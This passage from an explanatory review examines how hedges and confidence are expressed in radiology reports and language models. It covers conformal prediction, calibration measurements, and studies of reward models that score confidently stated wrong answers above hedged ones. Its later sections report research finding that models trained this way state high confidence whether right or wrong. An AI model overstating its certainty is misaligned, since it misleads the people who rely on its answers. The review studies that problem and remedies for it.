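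On X-rays from another collection, the ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.034. Three clinicians also scored every sentence in 50 reports. The correlation between the model's confidence and their average rating was 0.268, up from 0.069 before training. With so few reports, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.5.

The radiologist's report is also an imperfect standard. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, by Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), radiologists judged 30 of the 97 original human reports clinically unacceptable. They also checked 970 generated reports on the same 97 studies against the images. Of 14 automatic measures, GREEN agreed best with the radiologists' judgments, with a correlation of 0.70. Agreement between CheXbert labels, the kind of measure that UR²-MLLM's accuracy reward uses, had a correlation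 of −0.13, not significantly different from zero.

ConRad's confidence also means something different from a hedge. A confidence score of 9 after "this may represent pneumonia" means the radiologist's report probably supports the sentence, not that the patient probably has pneumonia. A cautious sentence is easier to support than a firm one, so a model could get high scores by hedging.

### Prediction sets

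Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to decide which of a model's answers can't be ruled out, without changing the model. *CONRep* (Elyassirad, Gheiji and colleagues, 2026) applied it to MedGemma and the contrastive model BioMedCLIP, using 3,001 chest X-rays with radiologists' labels for ten findings.

Both models give each finding a probability p. For MedGemma, p is the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the finding is present. For BioMedCLIP, p is computed from the X-ray's similarity to a prompt with the finding and to one without it. The misfit of the answer "present" is 1 − p, and that of "absent" is p. Elyassirad and colleagues measure the misfit of the true answer on 30% of the X-rays and set a threshold so that a share α of these values exceeds it. The prediction set for a new X-ray contains every answer whose misfit is no higher than the threshold.

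With a threshold of 0.7, for example, a p of 0.8 gives the set "present", and a p of 0.5 gives both answers, which CONRep reports as uncertain. If the new X-rays come from the same population as the labelled ones, the set C(x) contains the true answer Y with a probability of

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P\bigl(Y\in C(x)\bigr)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where n is the number of labelled X-rays used to set the threshold. The lower limit holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the threshold adapts to them.

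This guarantee is an average over all patients. If 5% of patients have a disease and α is 0.05, a method that answers "absent" for everyone satisfies the guarantee and misses every case. The error rate among certain answers can also be higher than α, because a set with both answers can't be wrong, so the errors fall on the certain cases. At α = 0.1, MedGemma was certain about consolidation in 61% of X-rays. If 10% of all its sets were wrong, about 16% of its certain answers were wrong.

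The table shows the results for six findings at α = 0.1.

| Finding | MedGemma, share certain | AUC, certain | AUC, uncertain | BioMedCLIP, share certain | AUC, certain | AUC, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 74% | 0.92 | 0.64 | 45% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Consolidation | 61% | 0.89 | 0.68 | 53% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Pneumothorax | 72% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 49% | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Fibrosis | 16% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 11% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
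| Atelectasis | 56% | 0.66 | 0.56 | 5% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Calcification | 19% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 8% | 0.57 | 0.40 |

For findings that the models detect well, predictions were much more reliable on the cases that conformal prediction classed as certain than on the uncertain ones. For atelectasis, it classed only 5% of X-rays as certain for BioMedCLIP, which ranked even those worse than chance. Elyassirad and colleagues write that conformal prediction does not "repair" weak predictors.

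Some of BioMedCLIP's figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At α = 0.2, it gave a definite answer about calcification for only 14% of X-rays. Only those answers could be wrong, so at least 86% of its sets were right, but the formula's upper limit is near 80%. Either the threshold was set more cautiously than intended or the published numbers contain an error.

CONRep also labels whole impressions written by MedGemma as certain, uncertain or highly uncertain, based on their BioMedCLIP similarity to the X-ray. The coverage guarantee means little here because the method sets its threshold as if every generated impression fit its X-ray. Coverage of 90% therefore means only that about 90% of new impressions match their X-rays better than the worst-matching tenth of the earlier ones did. At α = 0.1, the average similarity to the radiologist's impression was 0.737 for certain cases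 and 0.666 for highly uncertain ones. This similarity was also measured with BioMedCLIP, and contrastive models often miss a "no", so a high score doesn't rule out a reversed finding.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested methods that select several of ten generated reports so that at least one is acceptable. To see what happens when this guarantee rests on the wrong definition of a good report, they set the thresholds by agreement between CheXbert labels and then had radiologists judge the results. With a target of 70%, one method reached 67% to 68% with about five reports per patient. Another reached 75% to 76%, but only by keeping nearly all ten.

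A model can also base its hedges on measured uncertainty. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) gave a report-writing model conformal intervals from a program that outlines brain tumours. A radiologist who didn't know which reports had used the intervals rated how well the hedges matched the intervals' width. The average rating was 2.1 out of 5 without the intervals and 4.6 with them, though on only ten cases.

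## Language models trained on imprecisely hedged text

General language models learn hedges from many writers who share no scale for them. The radiology cases suggest that this could cause problems. If writers mean different things by "likely", a model that imitates them learns, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) puts it, "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do". Developers then usually train the model further on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose the surer-sounding answer, this preference training rewards a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Researchers have measured parts of this argument only separately, so the whole is still an inference.

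### What imitation teaches

A language model trains by predicting the next word of a text. Its loss is lowest when the probability it gives each word equals the share of writers who use that word in the same context, whether or not those writers were right.

Suppose experts and beginners answer questions on a forum, and their posts don't reveal who is who. The counts below are invented.

| Writers | "I think it's" | Of these, right | "I'm sure it's" | Of these, right |
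|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 800 | 720 (90%) | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Beginners | 200 | 100 (50%) | 300 | 165 (55%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 820 (82%) | 400 | 260 (65%) |

Both groups are right more often when they write "I'm sure" than when they write "I think". Across the whole forum, though, answers after "I think" are right more often, because experts wrote most of them. A model that imitates the forum will therefore be wrong more often after "I'm sure it's" than after "I think it's".

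Contrastive models have the same problem when two radiologists use "cannot exclude pneumonia" differently. Like language models, they learn from what occurs together, so a model of either kind that can't distinguish the writers learns a mix of their usages. But a contrastive model also trains on the patient's X-ray, which is evidence about the disease, while a language model usually has only other text.

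A contrastive model gains little from learning a hedge, but a language model has to predict the hedge as part of the text. Its loss rises whenever it expects "pneumonia" and the text reads "possible pneumonia". This may be why Alhamoud and colleagues found that a text-only language model separated affirmative captions from negated ones when CLIP did not.

### Certainty words in prompts

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) found the same reversal in real models that the invented forum would produce. They added 50 different phrases to trivia questions and had GPT-3 complete texts such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's". Over four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases that weakened the claim and 40% of the time after phrases that strengthened it. On one set, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would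 need to double check but maybe it's".

The table compares hedges with boosters, which are phrases such as "I'm certain", in six OpenAI models.

| Model | Accuracy after boosters | Accuracy after hedges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% |

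Every model except the smallest did better with hedges than with strengthening phrases. Some of this gap is probably due to grammar. On questions about capitals, the worst phrase was "We realize it's", with 14% accuracy, while many other phrases led to a perfect score. People usually write "we realize it's" before a concession, as in "we realize it's late", so the name of a city is an unlikely continuation.

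Zhou and colleagues looked for a cause by counting phrases in the question-and-answer forums of the Pile, a public collection of training text. "I'm sure" and "it must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "maybe it's" occurred 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people answering often write "I think" to be polite.

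Percentages were no more reliable than words. When the prompt ended with "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 answered 57% of one set of questions correctly. In 21 of 28 comparisons, it gave the right answer a lower probability when the prompt expressed 100% certainty than when it expressed 90%. Of 100 sampled uses of "100%" from the forums, 44 were negated, as in "not always 100% reliable", and only three expressed complete certainty.

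Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracies and the word counts but inferred the link between them, because they didn't train a model on altered text. Testing that link would take an experiment like the one proposed earlier for contrastive models, with the certainty phrases shuffled among the posts. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) extends the prompting method to factual statements, adding "possibly", "certainly" or a percentage and measuring the effect on accuracy and calibration.

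### How models read other people's hedges

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people and ten language models what speakers mean by 14 phrases expressing uncertainty. Respondents might read that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, then say how probable Maria thinks this is. They had no other information about Maria's boss, so they had to base their answer on the phrase.

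The researchers scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number for that phrase. Always choosing the most common number would score 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, so they differed widely in how they read the phrases. Gemini scored 25.4% and GPT-4 scored 24.4%, and seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person. The two lowest scores came from small models, OLMo (7 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion).

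The successful models outperformed individual people by staying close to the most common interpretation, as one would expect from imitation. Their answers also varied less than people's did. This helps them interpret an average speaker, but not a radiologist who writes "cannot exclude" on every normal film.

The models did worse when they could draw on their own knowledge of whether a statement was true. In a second test, the speakers expressed beliefs about general-knowledge statements, some true and some false. For the same phrase, the six best models rated the speaker's certainty 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap reached 49.5 points for "possible". People showed a much smaller gap. With 400 further statements, nine of the ten models again showed a gap, from 5.9 points in OLMo to 17.3 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

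If the same bias occurs in medicine, it would affect researchers who use language models to read reports. A model that assigns a low probability to pneumonia in a patient might interpret "possible pneumonia" as less likely than the radiologist meant. Rabaey and colleagues probably avoided some of this bias by hiding the finding's name when their models compared phrases.

### Asking a model how sure it is

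Researchers can prompt a language model to state its confidence, whereas a contrastive model returns only similarities. But the stated confidence is itself generated text, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's knowledge.

A language model's measured calibration depends on how it is asked to state its confidence. Wang and colleagues, whose method for scoring radiologists' phrases also works for language models, asked three models from 2024 to answer questions and give their confidence as either a probability or one of twelve expressions such as "Probably". GPT-4o had supplied the expressions and a probability curve for each, and in the table, each expression is scored by its curve's average. SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA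 contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The last two columns show the expected calibration error (ECE) after a correction fitted on half of the questions, using the known answers.

| Questions | Model | ECE, number | ECE, phrase | ECE, corrected number | ECE, corrected phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| SciQ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
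| SciQ | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| TruthfulQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Phrases were better calibrated than numbers in all six comparisons, but the advantage mostly disappeared after the correction. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o was right 30% of the time when it gave numbers and 35% of the time when it used phrases. If it was overconfident throughout, its ECE of 0.52 with numbers implies an average confidence of 82%, compared with 57% for phrases. The phrases seem to have helped mainly by lowering the stated confidence, which a simple rescaling can also do.

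Neither form separated right answers from wrong ones very well. After the correction, GPT-4o's phrases had a Brier score of 0.18 on SciQ, where the model was right 73% of the time. Giving every answer a confidence of 73% would score 0.20, only slightly worse.

Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's phrases and meanings with a set taken from a survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. They scored these phrases by their whole curves, so the figures differ from those in the table. GPT-4o's ECE on SciQ was 0.11 with its own set and 0.20 with the survey's, and on TruthfulQA it was 0.26 and 0.37. Claude and Gemini also did better with GPT-4o's set, so the advantage didn't depend on each model having its own meanings. The phrases and their meanings changed together, so it's hard to say which mattered. A person who reads "probably" applies a human meaning, so the survey set's worse figures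 may be closer to what users experience.

Results from 2026 don't settle whether words or numbers are better for expressing confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with the probabilities that models assign to the words of their answers, and finds that which is better can depend on the method of measurement, even for the same answers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares hedging words, refusals to answer and numerical confidence. It uses short stories in which the evidence either settles a yes-or-no question or leaves it open, so the researchers know in advance whether "is" or "might" is the right word, which is rarely as clear in radiology.

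Small models can be much worse than the three that Wang and colleagues tested. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that stated nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities that models gave to their own words distinguished right from wrong answers considerably better than their stated confidence did. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who looked at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and found that the signals for being right and for sounding confident were unrelated directions. A model can therefore contain useful information about its own reliability that its wording doesn't convey.

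### Raters, reward models and tone

*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay, argues that preference training teaches models to sound sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, using 49 differently worded instructions, most of which asked for an expression of certainty. The models expressed certainty in 20% of their answers and doubt in 14%. The certain answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, but almost half of the answers that sounded certain were wrong.

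In the GPT and LLaMA-2 families, models without preference training produced more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while models with preference training produced more expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues then tested a public reward model, a program that scores answers during preference training. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges.

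Developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices with the formula

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. A gap of 5.89, the difference between the averages for plain statements and hedges, corresponds to a preference for the plain statement 99.7% of the time.

The people whose choices trained the reward model had a much weaker preference against hedging. Hedges occurred in 4.47% of the texts they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, and they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, the gap in reward should be only about 0.18. The reward model seems to have greatly amplified the raters' preference. However, this comparison is rough because the raters judged whole texts, while the reward model's test varied only the phrase that introduced the answer.

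The raters' slight tendency against hedged texts may reflect other flaws in those texts, since people who know less probably hedge more. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by testing five reward models on the same answer with and without a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" and "The answer is X"). The models included the one from the 2024 study and one that led a public ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When only the right answer was hedged, accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

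A short calculation shows what such scores would teach a language model. Suppose its answer has a probability q of being right. Let a be the extra reward for stating a right answer plainly instead of hedging it, and b the extra reward for hedging a wrong answer instead of stating it plainly. Hedging earns more on average when

$$q<\frac{b}{a+b}$$

provided that a and b are both positive. With a = 1 and b = 3, the model does best to hedge whenever it is less than 75% sure. But if the reward model prefers plain statements even when they are wrong, b is negative, and the plain statement earns more at every level of q. Training on that reward would teach the model never to hedge, however little it knew. This is an inference from the scores, since Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on them.

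They did find a partial remedy. They located the direction in a reward model's activations that best separates hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

where h is the list of activations, p the direction, scaled to length 1, and α the strength of the removal. With α = 1, the reward models favoured plain statements on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedges where they didn't. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

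A related correction was less reliable. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and its ability to pick the right answer. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35, so the correction has to be adjusted for each model.

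Reward models can also learn to favour hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the rank correlation between one reward model's preferences and the number of extra hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26 after it was trained on pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and more hedged. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models preferred vague statements and jargon more often than people did. A vague sentence can sound confident while committing its author to very little, so penalising hedges doesn't necessarily make a model more precise.

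Some developers discourage hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to caption images and multiplies its reward by about 0.905 for every hedge beyond an allowance that grows with the length of the caption, so five extra hedges cut the reward to 61%. This is meant to stop the model from avoiding mistakes by hedging everything, a loophole that UR²-MLLM's reward may have left open. But the penalty depends on a list of words and not on the image, so once the allowance is used up, "possibly" lowers the reward as much for a blurred object as for a clear one.

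### Working out who is writing

A capable language model may not have to average over all writers, because the rest of a text often reveals who wrote it. In the forum example, it could weight each group by how likely that group is to have written the post:

$$P(\text{right}\mid h,c)=\sum_{w}P(w\mid h,c)\,P(\text{right}\mid h,w)$$

where h is the phrase, c the rest of the text and w the kind of writer. If the text makes it 90% likely that an expert wrote a post, "I'm sure" goes with a right answer 91% of the time and "I think" 86% of the time. The natural order is restored. A language model that reads a whole radiology report could use the same kind of evidence, much as the doctors in Bangkok used a description of the appendix to work out that "cannot be excluded" meant no.

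The evidence that larger models do this is indirect. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto measured a gap between hedges and boosters of 7.6 points in GPT-3 Davinci and 2.9 in GPT-4, but GPT-4 could also answer more of the questions, so a phrase was less likely to cause errors. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' stated confidence changed less when researchers reworded the request, but stable confidence can still be wrong. As evidence against the idea, one of the larger models Belem and colleagues tested had the biggest gap between true and false statements in their second set. However, they identified speakers only by name, so the models had no information about a speaker's habits.

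Even a perfect guess about who wrote a text would help a model interpret hedges more than use them, because the model's own accuracy can differ from the writer's. Suppose it imitates experts who are right 90% of the time when they write "I think", but its own answers are right only 60% of the time. Its hedges will sound like an expert's but overstate its accuracy by 30 percentage points.

### Training against outcomes

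To correct that, developers have to compare what the model writes with what turns out to be true and consider how people read it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of a model's answers to difficult questions about capitals, without the answers themselves. The participants relied on the model about 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it made a plain statement with no hedge. When it hedged, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

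In another test, the model's confident mistakes had lasting effects. When the model expressed certainty about five wrong answers in the first 20 of 50 rounds, participants made the right choice in 86% of the rounds with reliable wording. A group whose model was reliable throughout made the right choice in 97% of all rounds. Hedging five right answers did not have this effect, and that group made the right choice in 98% of the reliable rounds. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth.

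In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) define a model as calibrated for a reader if the forecasts the reader makes after reading the model's text are calibrated. "Likely" then needs no fixed meaning, because the definition depends on the probability that the word leads the reader to assign.

They trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, Llama 2 wrote several paragraphs about each question, a stronger model combined these into one, and Llama 2 then trained on the combined texts. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the combined text would express about 90% confidence in that band. In the second stage, a simulated reader read the model's paragraph and gave a probability to each possible answer, and the model was rewarded using the same logarithmic scoring rule as ConRad.

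The table compares the results with a version of Llama 2 trained only to be accurate. All the training questions were trivia.

| Test | Reader | ECE, trained for accuracy | ECE, after first stage | ECE, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | People | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Trivia | Simulated | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| SciQ | Simulated | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | Simulated | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
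| Biographies | Simulated | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

With human readers, the model trained for accuracy was right 59.6% of the time and the fully trained one 60.1%, so better calibration didn't reduce accuracy. The accuracy-trained model's ECE of 0.404 equals its error rate, which is what happens when readers completely trust whatever a plain text states. However, Band and colleagues had told the readers to set aside their own knowledge.

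Only the second stage uses outcomes, and with human readers it accounts for about a sixth of the improvement. The first stage relies on how consistent the model's answers are, which fails when the model is consistently wrong. On SciQ, where the questions differed from those in training, the second stage accounted for 0.100 of the 0.226 total improvement. Calibration only partly carried over to new subjects. On the biomedical questions, the fully trained model was right 39% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.342.

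The trained model also writes many percentages. Asked which gene causes Tay-Sachs disease, it gave the correct gene, HEXA, a 70% likelihood and another gene 30%, while the version trained for accuracy just named HEXA. Percentages avoid the imprecision of hedges, but they don't settle what "likely" means, and a radiologist who doesn't dictate in percentages couldn't copy this approach.

Applying the method to radiology would require outcomes such as CT results or final diagnoses. A model would earn a high reward for "cannot exclude pneumonia" only if doctors who read the phrase estimated the chance of pneumonia fairly accurately. ConRad's reward depends on the radiologist's report instead of the patient's diagnosis.
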